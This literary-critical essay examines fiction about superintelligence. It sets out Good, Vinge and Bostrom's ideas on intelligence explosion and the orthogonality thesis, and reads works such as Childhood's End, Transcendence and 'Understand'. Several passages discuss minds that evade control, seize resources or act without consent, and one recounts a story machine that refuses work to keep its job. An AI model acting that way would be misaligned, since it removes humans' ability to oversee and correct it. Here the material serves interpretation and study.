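# Superintelligence and the Singularity in Fiction: How Humans Become Godlike and What the Endings Say About Their Goals

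## What these stories are about and the terms needed to read them

For about a century, science fiction writers have described how humans might become, merge with or be controlled by minds far greater than their own. Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953) has one of the best-known endings of this kind. The last generation of human children stop being separate people and become a single mind, which leaves to join a much larger one, the Overmind. Its departure dissolves the Earth and kills the last man, who has stayed to watch.

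Readers can see clearly what the new mind can do, but its reasons are harder to make out. It may have needed the planet's energy, or it may have had no further use for the planet. The two readings imply quite different answers to the question of what a mind greater than human would want, which arises in nearly every story where people become godlike.

The wish behind these stories is older than the genre. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a set of replies to the writer Vernor Vinge, wrote that most earlier thinking about human transcendence was spiritual and looked to prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. In the last century people also began to look to technology, which the contributor called "techno-transcendentalism". This newer thinking has its own technical terms, most of which came from a statistician, a novelist and a philosopher.

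### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singularity

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skill. A pocket calculator does not qualify, because it is better than people only at arithmetic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* and left open what the mind runs on, so a superintelligence may have begun as one person, a group or a machine.

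Most later writers on how such a mind might arise start from an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this loop an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

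Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. The loop accelerates only if each gain in ability more than offsets the added difficulty of the next improvement. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, suggested one way it could stall. The best achievable software might improve only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Every tenfold increase in hardware would then produce the same improvement, and progress would feel slower and slower for the money spent.

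Good's argument already drew on fiction. He said that hardly anyone outside science fiction had raised the problem of control, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He also recalled a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good thought this was no great obstacle, since the machine could keep acquiring new equipment until it had improved itself out of all recognition. But the machine in the story could start the explosion and prefers not to, so its wants decide what happens. In a 1959 passage collected by the writer Pablo Stafforini, Good had made the same point about the whole future. He wrote that utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled matters, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

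The word "singularity" in its present sense comes mainly from Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, under *Singularity*, quotes his January 1983 column in *Omni*, where he compared the coming transition to the impenetrable centre of a black hole. He gave a fuller account in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He argued that once minds greater than human drive progress, it will speed up sharply and will probably include the making of still greater minds at still shorter intervals. The singularity is the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected it within thirty years, and said that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.

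The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" in the 1950s for the ever-accelerating pace of technology. Vinge thought this left out the superhuman mind, which he considered essential. His use of the term also doesn't require anything to become infinite. He explained in 2005 that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity breaks down, and in physics a place where the rules change profoundly.

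An intelligence explosion occurs when a mind improves itself and so gets better at improving itself. The singularity is the change everyone else experiences when minds greater than human take over the course of events and people can no longer predict what will happen. Writers often treat the two terms as synonyms, but the children in Clarke's *Childhood's End* never redesign themselves, so the novel has a singularity without an intelligence explosion.

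Stories also differ in how long the change takes. Vinge called a transition lasting years a soft takeoff and gave Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* as an example. He called a transition that takes perhaps under a hundred hours, without obvious warning, a hard takeoff, and put Greg Bear's "Blood Music" in this category. He found it difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which resembles a natural disaster and may leave no room for planning. So in a hard-takeoff story, the new mind's initial goals matter enormously because nobody has time to correct them.

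Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He admitted that he could not say precisely what the strong kind would be like, but he doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog time, would produce any human insight. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence rests on the weak model. Much fiction does too, and a character who is only a faster human can be expected to want human things.

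### Routes from people and routes from machines

Vinge listed four ways science might produce a mind greater than human. In his 2005 talk, he named works of fiction for most of his routes, and the table pairs the two lists.

| Route in the 1993 essay | Where it starts | A story Vinge named for it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent | A machine | Hannes Alfvén, *The End of Man?* |
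| A large computer network and its users "wake up" as one entity | People and machines together | Bruce Sterling, "Maneki Neko" |
| Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman | People | Poul Anderson, "Kings Who Die" |
| Biology improves the human intellect | People | Vernor Vinge, "Win a Nobel Prize!" |

The first route is artificial intelligence. Vinge called the contrasting approach Intelligence Amplification. In 1993 the term covered networks and interfaces, and by 2005 he had added biology. The network route is hard to classify because it begins with people only if the users are part of the mind that wakes up. They are closer to bystanders if the network wakes up around them, and Vinge's 2005 list includes the internet coming to life as a separate path.

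Fiction described the human routes to superintelligence early. Anderson's 1962 story was the earliest Vinge knew of in which linking a computer to a brain raises intelligence. Vinge's own "Bookworm, Run!" followed in 1966, with a chimpanzee as the first experimental subject.

Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would be easier than designing a superhuman mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of development in humans. He had hoped it would also be safer, but regretted that he could not show this. Amplifying a few individuals creates what one of his reviewers called a rather sinister elite. People have also evolved over millions of years to be ready to treat competition as deadly, so a creature designed from nothing might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". His friend Mike Gannis joked that if people are going to turn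 themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first, an objection Vinge repeated in 2005.

So a human origin does not guarantee humane goals, and it may not guarantee lasting ones. Vinge argued that a mind that lives indefinitely has to grow, because one that stays the same size will look more like a repeating tape loop than a person after a few thousand years. But he asked what fellow-feeling a mind that has grown enough can have, when it looks back, with the soul it started as. He also expected greater minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, which would make it unclear whose wants are in question. These difficulties are peculiar to stories in which a person becomes the superintelligence. The reader knows the person's original goals and has to ask what is left of them, whereas a story about a machine has to explain where the machine's goals came from.

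### Final goals, instrumental goals and the orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Someone who plays the piano every evening just to play has playing as a final goal. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filling in a tax return. People do not ordinarily feel a drive to do this, but they do it because trouble with the tax authorities would interfere with things they care about.

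The distinction matters because readers can seldom tell from behaviour alone which kind of goal a character has. A character who keeps gathering power may want it for its own sake or may need it for something the author has not yet revealed.

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A first-rate accountant, for example, can use the same skill to work for a hospital or a fraudster. The name comes from geometry, where "orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. He allowed some exceptions. A very stupid system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

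The example of accountants understates the claim, because humans vary so little. Bostrom wrote that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different but are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. An artificial mind's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The island has a limited number of grains to count, but more matter and energy always allow more paperclips. This difference will matter for the endings of stories. Unbounded optimisation means pursuing a goal that more resources always serve better, so that the agent never has enough.

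Many readers will object that a great mind would see what is good and want it. Bostrom's reply is that by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He could grant that moral facts exist, and even that anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, because an agent might plan superbly and still lack the ability to grasp them. The reply works for intelligence in that narrow sense, but it fits less well with his own definition of superintelligence, which included general wisdom. A novelist whose godlike characters outgrow cruelty could claim to be taking that part of the definition seriously.

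The thesis is also weaker than it first sounds, because it concerns which combinations of mind and goal are possible, not which are likely or easy to build. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, similarly stresses that he supposes only that a superintelligent AI could have stable and overwhelming final goals. For minds that began as people, the original person's motives offer another basis for prediction. Uploading means copying a person's mind to run on a computer, and Bostrom thought that an upload might inherit the original's motives and keep some of them even after enhancement to superintelligence. He cautioned that the copying or the later enhancement could corrupt those motives. People also let their final goals drift in ordinary life, often without quite knowing what the goals were.

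### Six kinds of ending

What becomes of the superintelligence, and of the humans around it, falls into six kinds.

- Expansion: the superintelligence turns the matter and energy within reach to its own purposes.
- Departure: it leaves the human world, or physical space altogether.
- Merger: it absorbs separate persons into one mind.
- Custody: it stays and manages human lives.
- Creation: it makes a new universe or new life.
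- Collapse: it dies, loses its powers or comes undone.

This scheme is specific to this reference, and a critic with other interests would group the stories differently. A single story may have several of these endings. *Childhood's End* has a merger and a departure, and it also has an expansion if the mind consumed the Earth for a purpose rather than just destroying it while leaving.

The labels record what a mind does, and most of the disagreement is over what its actions show about its reasons. A mind that departs may have lost interest in matter, or it may have gone to look for more of it. A custodian may love the people in its care, or it may be carrying out an instruction given long ago. When the text supplies a motive, that motive counts for more than the label. Otherwise, the ending is compatible with several final goals and supports none of them strongly.

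### What each kind of evidence can show

Close readings of individual stories can show what an author had a superintelligence do and the reasons given in the text, but not how common such an ending is, let alone how probable it would be in the world. Critics, philosophers and scholars of religion identify the older ideas behind the plots, such as judgment and salvation, and often disagree with the obvious reading. Only counts across many works can check whether the famous examples are typical, and their reliability depends on which works are included and how they are categorized.

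The argument for unbounded optimisation is a different kind of evidence. It starts from premises about goals and resources rather than from any plot, and it leads to the prediction that most superintelligences should expand, which can be compared with the endings. If most fictional superintelligences do something else, either the argument is missing something or writers have other reasons for avoiding that ending. Choosing between those explanations requires a view on whether fiction can be evidence about real minds. Vinge gave grounds to doubt that it can when he held that writers cannot see past the singularity. Experiments and historical records can show how the stories have influenced researchers, readers and AI models. The stories do not need to be accurate for this, because a false picture of a superintelligence can influence people as much as a true one.

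## Stories in which one person becomes superintelligent

Of all fiction, stories in which one person becomes superintelligent most directly explore whether a person's goals survive enhancement, because the reader usually meets that person before the change.

A character who becomes superintelligent may change goals for two reasons. They may understand more and realise that an old aim rested on a mistake, or whatever raised their intelligence may also have altered the parts of the brain that produce desires. A head injury can also change what a person wants without making them wiser. There is reason to expect very intelligent minds to agree on what to want only if understanding itself changes people's aims, and authors seldom distinguish the two kinds of change.

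### Pollard's changing aims and Caster's disputed ones

In *The Man Who Evolved*, the American pulp writer Edmond Hamilton (1931) takes one man through six stages of enhancement in a single evening. John Pollard, a biologist, believes that cosmic rays cause evolution. He has built a chamber that concentrates them, so that fifteen minutes inside should carry a man through fifty million years of change, and he invites two old friends, Arthur Wright and Hugh Dutton, to work the switch. He says he will travel through humanity's future forms, find the most desirable one and bring everyone else to it.

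| Years ahead | Pollard's form | What he wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An ordinary, lanky man | To find the best future stage and move all humanity to it |
| 50 million | A physically perfect man of great intellect | To go further, although he says he could already do more for humanity than everyone alive |
| 100 million | A shrunken body with a head eighteen inches deep | To continue, and to kill his friends if they refuse to help |
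| 150 million | A head a yard across on tiny legs | To own the Earth and use it as a laboratory |
| 200 million | A grey head-like shape on two tentacles | Knowledge and power beyond the Earth |
| 250 million | A limbless brain four feet across | To satisfy his curiosity |
| 300 million | A mass of simple protoplasm | Nothing that Wright can detect |

The last change drives Dutton mad. He wrecks the laboratory, a fire breaks out, and Wright drags him from the burning house. Afterward, Wright wonders whether life evolves from protoplasm and returns to it forever without purpose, or whether some further change lies beyond his understanding.

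Pollard's progress seems to contradict the orthogonality thesis, because each level of intelligence brings its own aims. He is most dangerous in the middle of the sequence. After 150 million years of evolution, he would no more work for the benefit of humans than they would for the benefit of their animals. After another 50 million years, he finds ruling people as pointless as ruling an anthill. If real minds developed this way, we could stop a superintelligence bent on conquest by making it more intelligent.

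But Pollard stops wanting to conquer the world because the rays rebuild his whole body, not because he reasons his way out of it. He loses friendship, pride and ambition much as he loses his arms and ears. Hamilton's biology also can't support the prediction that all minds would follow the same path, since evolution acts on populations over generations and has no fixed route.

Pollard's curiosity, unlike his plan to benefit humanity, lasts until the final stage. Before he first enters the chamber, he says that no explorer was ever more eager, and at every later stage he wants the rays turned on again. When he has become a huge head and threatens to enslave humanity, Wright gets him back into the chamber by pointing out that if he stops now, he will never know what comes next. Curiosity was probably his strongest motive from the start. It leads him to destroy his own mind, the only one in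 the story that could have appreciated the answer.

Pollard tells his friends that he is no longer the man they knew, but Will Caster, in Wally Pfister's film *Transcendence* (2014), insists after his transformation that he is the same person, and nobody can be sure. Will is an artificial intelligence researcher who wants to understand the world, while his wife and colleague, Evelyn, wants to change it. An anti-AI extremist shoots Will with a bullet laced with radioactive polonium, and as he is dying, Evelyn and their friend Max Waters upload his mind.

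Almost as soon as the upload wakes, it asks for more computing power and a connection to the outside world, including the financial markets. Max takes this as a sign that it isn't Will. The evidence is weaker than he thinks, because power and information would help the real Will as much as an impostor, whatever their goals. Later, another researcher asks the upload whether it can prove that it is self-aware. It asks whether he can prove that he is, the same reply that Will's earlier, wholly artificial system gave.

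Evelyn connects the upload to the internet, and it makes a fortune and builds a laboratory under a desert town. Its microscopic machines cure the sick and disabled, but they also let Will speak and act through the people he has cured. Evelyn is frightened to discover that he is monitoring her body chemistry, and she eventually agrees to carry a virus that will destroy him. By the time she returns, he has grown a new human body. Government forces and the extremists then attack, fatally wounding Evelyn, and the extremists threaten to kill Max unless Will takes in the virus. Will has only enough power left to heal Evelyn or accept the virus, and he chooses the virus. He tells her that he was trying to heal the planet as she had dreamed of doing, and they die together. The virus shuts down computers and electricity around the world. In the last scene, Max finds a drop of water in the Casters'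 garden that still cleans polluted water, so some of the machines have apparently survived.

The ending suggests that the upload was Will all along. An impostor that wanted only to survive and spread would have had little reason to accept the virus for the sake of Max and Evelyn. But Will's goals may have changed. When he was alive he wanted to understand the world, while the upload set about repairing it, which had been Evelyn's ambition. His love for her may have lasted while his other goals gave way to hers. Philosophers have argued that a capable agent will usually try to keep its final goals intact, but Will could not protect his during the copying, which might have damaged them.

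The people who fear Will also have a point even if he is sincere, because he turns patients into extensions of himself while trying to help them. A good person who becomes superintelligent may keep the same goals but stop asking permission once he can act without it.

### Intelligence as a means to friendship

In Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), Charlie Gordon, a factory janitor with an IQ of 68, wants to be intelligent because he thinks clever people have plenty of friends and never feel lonely. Two doctors, Nemur and Strauss, offer him an operation that has already made a mouse named Algernon unusually good at mazes. The operation triples Charlie's intelligence over a few months, and he records the change in progress reports whose spelling and grammar gradually improve.

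By the definition in this reference, Charlie is a borderline superintelligence. He learns languages at great speed and overtakes his doctors in their own field, but Keyes shows a human genius rather than a new sort of mind. This makes Charlie's changing aims easier to follow than Pollard's. He realises that the workmates he thought of as friends had been making fun of him. They become uneasy about how he has changed and sign a petition that drives him out of the factory. In a restaurant he finds himself laughing along with customers at a slow-witted boy who has dropped some dishes, then recognises himself in the boy and is furious. He decides to use his mind to help people with similar disabilities.

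Charlie adopts his new aim because he understands the boy's humiliation and remembers his own. Of the protagonists in these six works, he is the best example of someone whose goals improve because he knows more. But his reaction depends on sympathy and a sense of shame that he already had. Someone with equal insight but no sympathy could have understood the same scene and kept laughing.

Algernon then becomes erratic and dies. Charlie's research shows that artificially increased intelligence fades at a rate proportional to the increase, so his own will fade quickly. He loses his languages, then his understanding of his own paper, then his spelling. He goes back to his old job, where the men who used to mock him now defend him from a newcomer. But he turns up at his former teacher's evening class, having forgotten that he no longer attends it, and her tears convince him to leave town. In his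 last report he advises Nemur to make more friends by letting people laugh at him, and asks for flowers on Algernon's grave.

Charlie wants friends at the end of the story, as he did at the beginning. Company looks like his final goal, and intelligence like an instrumental goal that he chose badly. His work for other disabled people might seem to be a separate, higher purpose. He stops only because he can no longer do it, and Keyes never suggests that he came to think it was mistaken.

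The heroine of Luc Besson's film *Lucy* (2014) becomes superintelligent by accident and has no plan for using her new intelligence. She is a student in Taipei when a criminal gang sews a bag of a synthetic drug into her abdomen to smuggle it abroad. A guard kicks her, the bag leaks, and the drug gives her access to more and more of her brain. The film relies on the myth that people normally use only a tenth of their brains. She escapes, kills several of her captors and has a surgeon remove the bag. She also phones her mother to say that she loves her, and by then she can remember even the taste of her mother's milk.

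Lucy soon tells a brain researcher, Professor Norman, that she is losing human feelings such as pain, fear and desire, and that she does not know what to do with the knowledge replacing them. Norman replies that life's only purpose has always been to pass on what it has learned, as a simple cell passes information to its descendants. Lucy accepts this and takes the rest of the drug. Her body turns into a black substance that builds a new kind of computer, while she travels back through time and touches the hand of an early human ancestor. She reaches full brain capacity and vanishes just as the gang's leader fires at her. The computer produces a storage device containing her knowledge, which Norman takes, and she tells a policeman by text message that she is everywhere.

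This is a departure ending with a gift left behind. Lucy's conversation with Norman matters more to the question of goals than her disappearance does. The most intelligent being on Earth has to ask an ordinary professor what to want, and his answer is not a good one, because the fact that cells pass on information does not show that Lucy ought to. She adopts his advice without any argument that a great mind would need. This fits the orthogonality thesis better than the idea that intelligence finds its own purpose, although Besson may have meant the advice as a deep truth that she is finally clever enough to accept.

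### A superior mind with no human past

*Odd John* (Stapledon, 1935) follows John Wainwright, who is born superior and so has no earlier human goals to preserve. An admiring older friend narrates John's life and admits that he does not understand him. John's mother carries him for eleven months, and he does not walk until he is six, but he learns to talk within about a week. He then becomes absorbed in mathematics, and at about five he leaves two university mathematicians arguing about the curvature of space at two in the morning.

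A month later John gives up mathematics because, he says, he knows all there is to know about it: "You can't suck the same piece of sugar for ever." He can also control his emotions, stopping anger when he does not want it and producing it when it seems useful. An ordinary person's feelings largely settle what they care about, but John must choose his feelings by some further standard, which the narrator never discovers.

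John commits several burglaries and kills a policeman before he is ten. EBSCO's *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon*, a reference summary, traces this period to a traumatic encounter with a local boy, after which John concentrates on physical strength and on understanding humanity. He gets rich from inventions and speculation, then becomes disillusioned. After a time alone in the Scottish wilderness, he searches for others of his kind and gathers them in a secret colony on a Pacific island. The colonists cause the deaths of the island's inhabitants and kill shipwrecked sailors who might report them.

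The colonists say their purpose is partly to build a new kind of community and partly to worship. Six great powers eventually discover them and send warships. The colonists can influence the sailors' minds. They consider using their powers against the rest of humanity, but judge that slaughter on such a scale would ruin them spiritually. They hold off their attackers while they continue their inner work, and destroy the island and themselves when they can no longer resist.

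John gave the colony all his energy, even though he put its chances of lasting at less than one in a million. This makes more sense if he valued what the colonists could do and become in the time they had. As an attempt to ensure the survival of his species, the colony would have been a desperate gamble. On the first reading, the colonists' deaths cut short a life he already valued but didn't defeat its purpose. The narrator indirectly supports this reading by saying he is sure that John died laughing, but he wasn't there, and he has never been able to interpret John's laughter.

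SF Encyclopedia's *Stapledon, Olaf* identifies an ideal of true community in Stapledon's fiction, which extends from a pair of lovers to a universe of "minded" worlds. John's need for companions is therefore part of Stapledon's wider view of what minds are for. Pollard, by contrast, loses the capacity for friendship and does not miss it. Both characters are far more intelligent than other people, but their authors drew opposite conclusions about whether such a mind would want company.

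### Two enhanced men in "Understand"

Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) has two enhanced men. Leon Greco, a holographic designer according to David's Book World, falls through ice and goes into a coma. An experimental drug, hormone K, repairs his neurons and unexpectedly raises his intelligence. A contributor to a Bowdoin course blog disputed the biology, but the comparison between the two men holds even if the biology is wrong, because both got their abilities from the same drug.

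The effect is greater in patients with worse brain damage, and Greco's had been severe. After his first gains, he asks, "is there a plateau?" (quoted in the study guide SuperSummary). More injections give him near-perfect recall and let him do several demanding things at once. The CIA takes an interest in him as a strategist. He escapes and gives himself a fourth dose, which causes convulsions that leave him with bruises, a bitten tongue and handfuls of his own hair.

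Greco had ordinary friends before he became superintelligent. At one point he chats to one of them, Jerry, while calculating how light reflects from a pair of gears in a hologram, and neither task needs his full attention. He soon drops these friends. He now wants to find and grasp large patterns in knowledge, in his own mind and eventually in the universe. "I want this more than anything I've ever wanted before," he says. He breaks codes, makes money and evades the government only as means to that end, and he has no wish to impress anyone. He leaves his pursuers a boast about his computer tampering only to make them mistake him for an arrogant man who can't resist showing off.

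The unsigned essay *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* argues that the drug mostly enlarged Greco's existing character. Before the accident, he already preferred to think alone, read more widely than he had time for and believed that his professors had nothing to teach him. The essay relies on a few remarks Greco makes about his past, which he may be remembering selectively. But its reading explains why a man who could now do almost anything chooses to study.

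Greco also wants more as he gets closer to his goal. He learns to watch his own thoughts form and to see the equations that describe them. Then he finds that a human brain cannot support the kind of self-understanding he wants. He plans to link his mind to computers, but the technology does not exist, so he intends to release a series of scientific breakthroughs that will push society into developing it. He has nothing against other people, but he now treats them as a means of getting the technology he needs.

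Then five of Greco's shares lose value at once, and the initials of the companies can be rearranged to spell his name. The message comes from Reynolds, another patient who has received hormone K. Reynolds has concentrated on society instead of pure knowledge, and he intends to save the world from itself by secretly influencing events, enhancing a few assistants and dealing with any who become a threat. He treats intelligence as a means and already has enough of it for this plan, while Greco wants intelligence for its own sake, so no amount would be enough for him.

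They meet in Reynolds's apartment in Philadelphia, and at first they are delighted with each other. Reynolds summarises a discovery about society in five words. Greco answers in seven, using the first four to show how his own version differs and the last three to state a consequence that Reynolds might have missed. Greco compares them to two poets composing an epic together. Both know that they are about to fight, so this is the only such conversation either man will ever have.

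Greco attacks by trying to force Reynolds's body into a feedback loop that would burst the blood vessels in his brain. Reynolds has never studied this technique, but he works out a defence within a second. His own weapon is the word "Understand", which completes a pattern from clues he has already planted in Greco's experience. Once Greco's mind assembles the pattern, comprehending how the command works kills him. He has almost no defence against this weapon because his strongest desire is to understand.

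In this report's terms, the story has a collapse ending for Greco and the start of a custody ending for everyone else. Reynolds survives and will go on managing human affairs, with no opportunity for the people concerned to agree or disagree. As he is losing, Greco defends Reynolds against the charge of tyranny, saying that ordinary people would mistake Reynolds for one of themselves and that "his judgement is optimal in questions of their affairs".

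At first sight, "Understand" supports the orthogonality thesis. The same drug gives two men, Greco and Reynolds, comparable abilities, and they understand each other almost perfectly, yet they still want different things. Neither has made a factual error that the other could correct. Greco can admit that Reynolds judges human affairs superbly and still have no interest in them. If intelligence led every mind to the same goal, their conversation should have brought their goals closer, but they hardly bother to argue.

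Chiang's story gives the orthogonality thesis only limited support. The thesis allows for a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips, while Chiang's characters are a scholar and a reformer, two familiar human types. They show at most that great intelligence leaves some choice of goals open. Greco also claims that ordinary notions of greed and ambition do not apply to an enhanced mind. If he means that no superintelligence could be greedy, he contradicts the thesis. He may mean only that he and Reynolds have outgrown greed, which is compatible with it.

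Reynolds wins because he had studied a more useful subject and prepared a weapon that Greco failed to anticipate. Greco has better control of his body, so Reynolds's victory doesn't establish that the better mind has the better morals. The story also includes too little about Reynolds's earlier life to show whether he wanted to save the world before he took the drug. If he did, the difference between the two men would predate their superintelligence.

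Another writer could use similar premises to reach the opposite conclusion. *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* mentions Greg Egan's story "Eugene", in which superintelligences all come to the same overriding preference never to have existed. Eugene contacts his parents before they have conceived him to tell them so. Each author chose whether the minds in his story would agree, so neither plot is evidence about which outcome is more likely.

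Greco and Reynolds might have settled their disagreement without a death. Greco wants to understand the universe and Reynolds wants to protect humanity, which are compatible goals. They conflict over resources and control, because Greco needs society to produce his technology and Reynolds needs to steer the same society away from disaster. Since they can predict each other so well, they might have agreed that Greco would wait a few decades or pursue his research under Reynolds's supervision. They rule out many crude attacks, such as poison on a doorknob, because each knows the other would foresee them, yet they make little effort to find a bargain. Reynolds might reply that he could never trust a more intelligent Greco to keep one. That would be a serious objection, because Greco plans to increase his intelligence without limit. *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* imagines this plan ending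 with the whole cosmos turned into hardware for Greco's mind. On that reading, Reynolds prevents an expansion ending by killing him.

### Why most of them fall

Five of these six protagonists die or lose their powers. Lucy avoids this by leaving ordinary physical existence. All six become cut off from ordinary people. Pollard feels contempt for his friends, and Greco loses interest in his. Charlie's workmates force him out, and Caster's wife and colleagues are afraid of what he has become. John has companions of his own kind, but his colony has to hide from everyone else.

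In these stories, only some of the isolation results from greater intelligence itself. Hamilton and Chiang suggest that a much greater mind would find human company dull, as an adult might tire of talking only to small children. Keyes puts much of the blame on the people Charlie leaves behind. They liked him better when they could look down on him, and if his coworkers at the factory had been more generous, he would have had a different life at the same IQ.

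The collapses also have varied causes, and they give little support to the idea that great intelligence destroys itself. Keyes comes closest to it, because Charlie's gains fade in proportion to their size. Hamilton has the highest form of humanity turn back into the lowest, but blames evolution. Greco's brain is near its limit, but Reynolds kills him before it can fail. John and Caster face armed enemies, and both accept death when they might have done more harm by resisting. Their endings imply that survival was not their final goal.

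The demands of plot explain much of the pattern. A protagonist who can outthink everyone has no difficulties left, so the author has to add an equal, a navy or a hidden flaw in the treatment. A fall also returns the world to one that readers recognise, and it spares the author from describing what a superintelligence would do over the next thousand years. Having only one superintelligent character can't be the whole explanation, because John has a colony and it is still destroyed. Like the others, he has few of his own kind and lives among a suspicious majority.

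Alan Glynn's novel *The Dark Fields* (2001) and its film adaptation, *Limitless* (2011), show how freely a storyteller can choose the ending. In both, a struggling writer named Eddie takes a drug that makes him brilliant. According to *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand*, the novel's Eddie tells his story from a Vermont motel after the drug has run out, mourning the mind he used to have. In the film, he keeps his abilities and runs for the Senate. Both versions have much the same premise about intelligence, so that premise cannot determine whether his story ends badly.

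## Stories in which the whole of humanity is transformed

A lone superintelligence in fiction usually faces a frightened majority. Stories in which everyone changes at once have no such majority, but they raise a problem of consent. A species cannot volunteer as one person can for an operation or a drug, so most people in these stories are changed without choosing it. Few people remain unchanged to compare humanity's old aims with its new ones.

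### Higher intelligence without a merger

People change less in Poul Anderson's novel *Brain Wave* (1954) than in the other works. The solar system has spent millions of years inside a field that slows nerve signals. When the Earth drifts out of it, every creature with a brain becomes several times more intelligent. The book opens with a rabbit working out how to escape a trap.

People quit jobs that now bore them, and food supplies and governments break down. Sheila Corinth, a physicist's wife who was content with her old life, finds her new thoughts unbearable. She damages her own brain with an electric shock machine and regains something like her old mind. Other people plan to launch a device that would restore the field around the whole planet, but supporters of the change stop them. Nobody agreed to the original change, and its supporters are now imposing it on anyone who would rather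 go back.

The enhanced humans build starships and find other inhabited worlds, where the inhabitants are no more intelligent than humans used to be. They decide to emigrate and leave the Earth to people such as Archie Brock, a farmhand with an intellectual disability who has become able to run the farm alone, and to the animals that now help him. The emigrants plan to help younger civilisations discreetly, without ruling them.

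The people who leave want to explore and be useful, as many people did before the change, and those who stay can understand why they are going. Anderson can keep their motives clear because he gave them faster human brains. That is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity, so Anderson tells us little about what a mind of a different quality would want.

### Mergers with and without permission

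In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End*, humanity changes without the help of machines. Aliens called the Overlords take control of Earth, and Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi* (2013) points out that their power and apparent altruism prevent any effective opposition. They hide their bodies for fifty-five years because they look like devils. Some decades later, human children begin to dream of other worlds, then to move objects by thought, and finally to ignore their parents. Karellen, the Overlords' leader, waits until then to tell the world why he came. According to SuperSummary's *Childhood's End*, he says that the Overmind sent the Overlords to help bring about a new race through an evolution of mind rather than body.

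By the time Karellen explains this, nobody can refuse. The parents can only stand and watch, according to EBSCO, and the children are too young to consent. Humanity loses all its descendants in one generation. The adults have no more children, and the members of one island colony blow themselves up.

Over the following decades the children merge into a single being. LitCharts' *Childhood's End* describes the night when Jan Rodricks, the last man, notices that the Moon has moved. The children have turned it in play, to exercise their strength. They later destroy the Earth by drawing out its energy as they leave.

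Clarke compares the Earth to the food stored in a grain of wheat, which feeds the young plant while it climbs towards the Sun. SparkNotes calls the purposes of the destruction mysterious, but the comparison suggests that the new mind probably destroyed the planet because it needed the energy, not because it had lost interest in its birthplace. It needed that energy once, to be born, and it leaves the Sun behind. Nothing in the scene suggests that its need for energy will keep growing.

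Karellen suspects that the Overmind is trying to grow and widen its awareness by taking in one species after another, although he admits that this is only a theory. He also says that humans, if left alone, might have developed their mental powers in a way that poisoned other minds. The Overmind could therefore want both to grow and to protect other minds. If it does want to grow, it wants minds more than matter, and it takes them without asking. But Karellen is guessing at its motives, because he serves the Overmind but his species can never join it.

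Readers have disagreed for seventy years about whether Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* ends happily. Much depends on whether Jeffrey Greggson, the first child to change, still exists in any sense inside the new mind, and Clarke includes no scene that would settle this.

Greg Bear developed his novel *Blood Music* (1985) from the story that Vinge cited. Vergil Ulam, a researcher at a Californian biotechnology company, makes some of his own white blood cells intelligent. When his employers order him to destroy them, he smuggles them out by injecting them into himself. The cells improve his body, discover that a world exists outside it, and escape. Within weeks they have dissolved and rebuilt most of the life in North America.

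Ulam accepted the risk for himself and, in effect, for everybody else. The cells record each person they absorb in enough detail for that person to go on thinking inside them, sometimes in many copies, so they regard the loss of a body as a small matter. They absorb millions of people without asking, but two characters get something closer to a choice. Michael Bernard, an infected scientist, shuts himself in a German isolation laboratory, talks with the cells in his own blood and comes to want what they offer. Suzy McKenzie, a young woman in New York whom the cells have not absorbed, meets copies of her family, who invite her to join them.

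In Bear's imagined physics, observers help determine the laws of nature, and the huge number of thinking cells in one place begins to strain those laws. The cells respond by leaving ordinary matter for a realm of thought, where they can do more thinking than one planet can hold. From Earth, this looks like a departure ending, but the motive is much the same as in an expansion ending.

The latest prominent merger story is Vince Gilligan's Apple TV series *Pluribus*, which began in November 2025. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Pluribus*, astronomers decode a radio signal from space as instructions for making viral RNA. The resulting virus links billions of people in an event called the Joining, after which they think and feel as one, live in complete peace and cannot lie. Thirteen people are immune, according to MEAWW's *‘Pluribus’ creator Vince Gilligan shares update about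 Season 2*. One of them is Carol Sturka, a bad-tempered novelist whose partner dies during the Joining.

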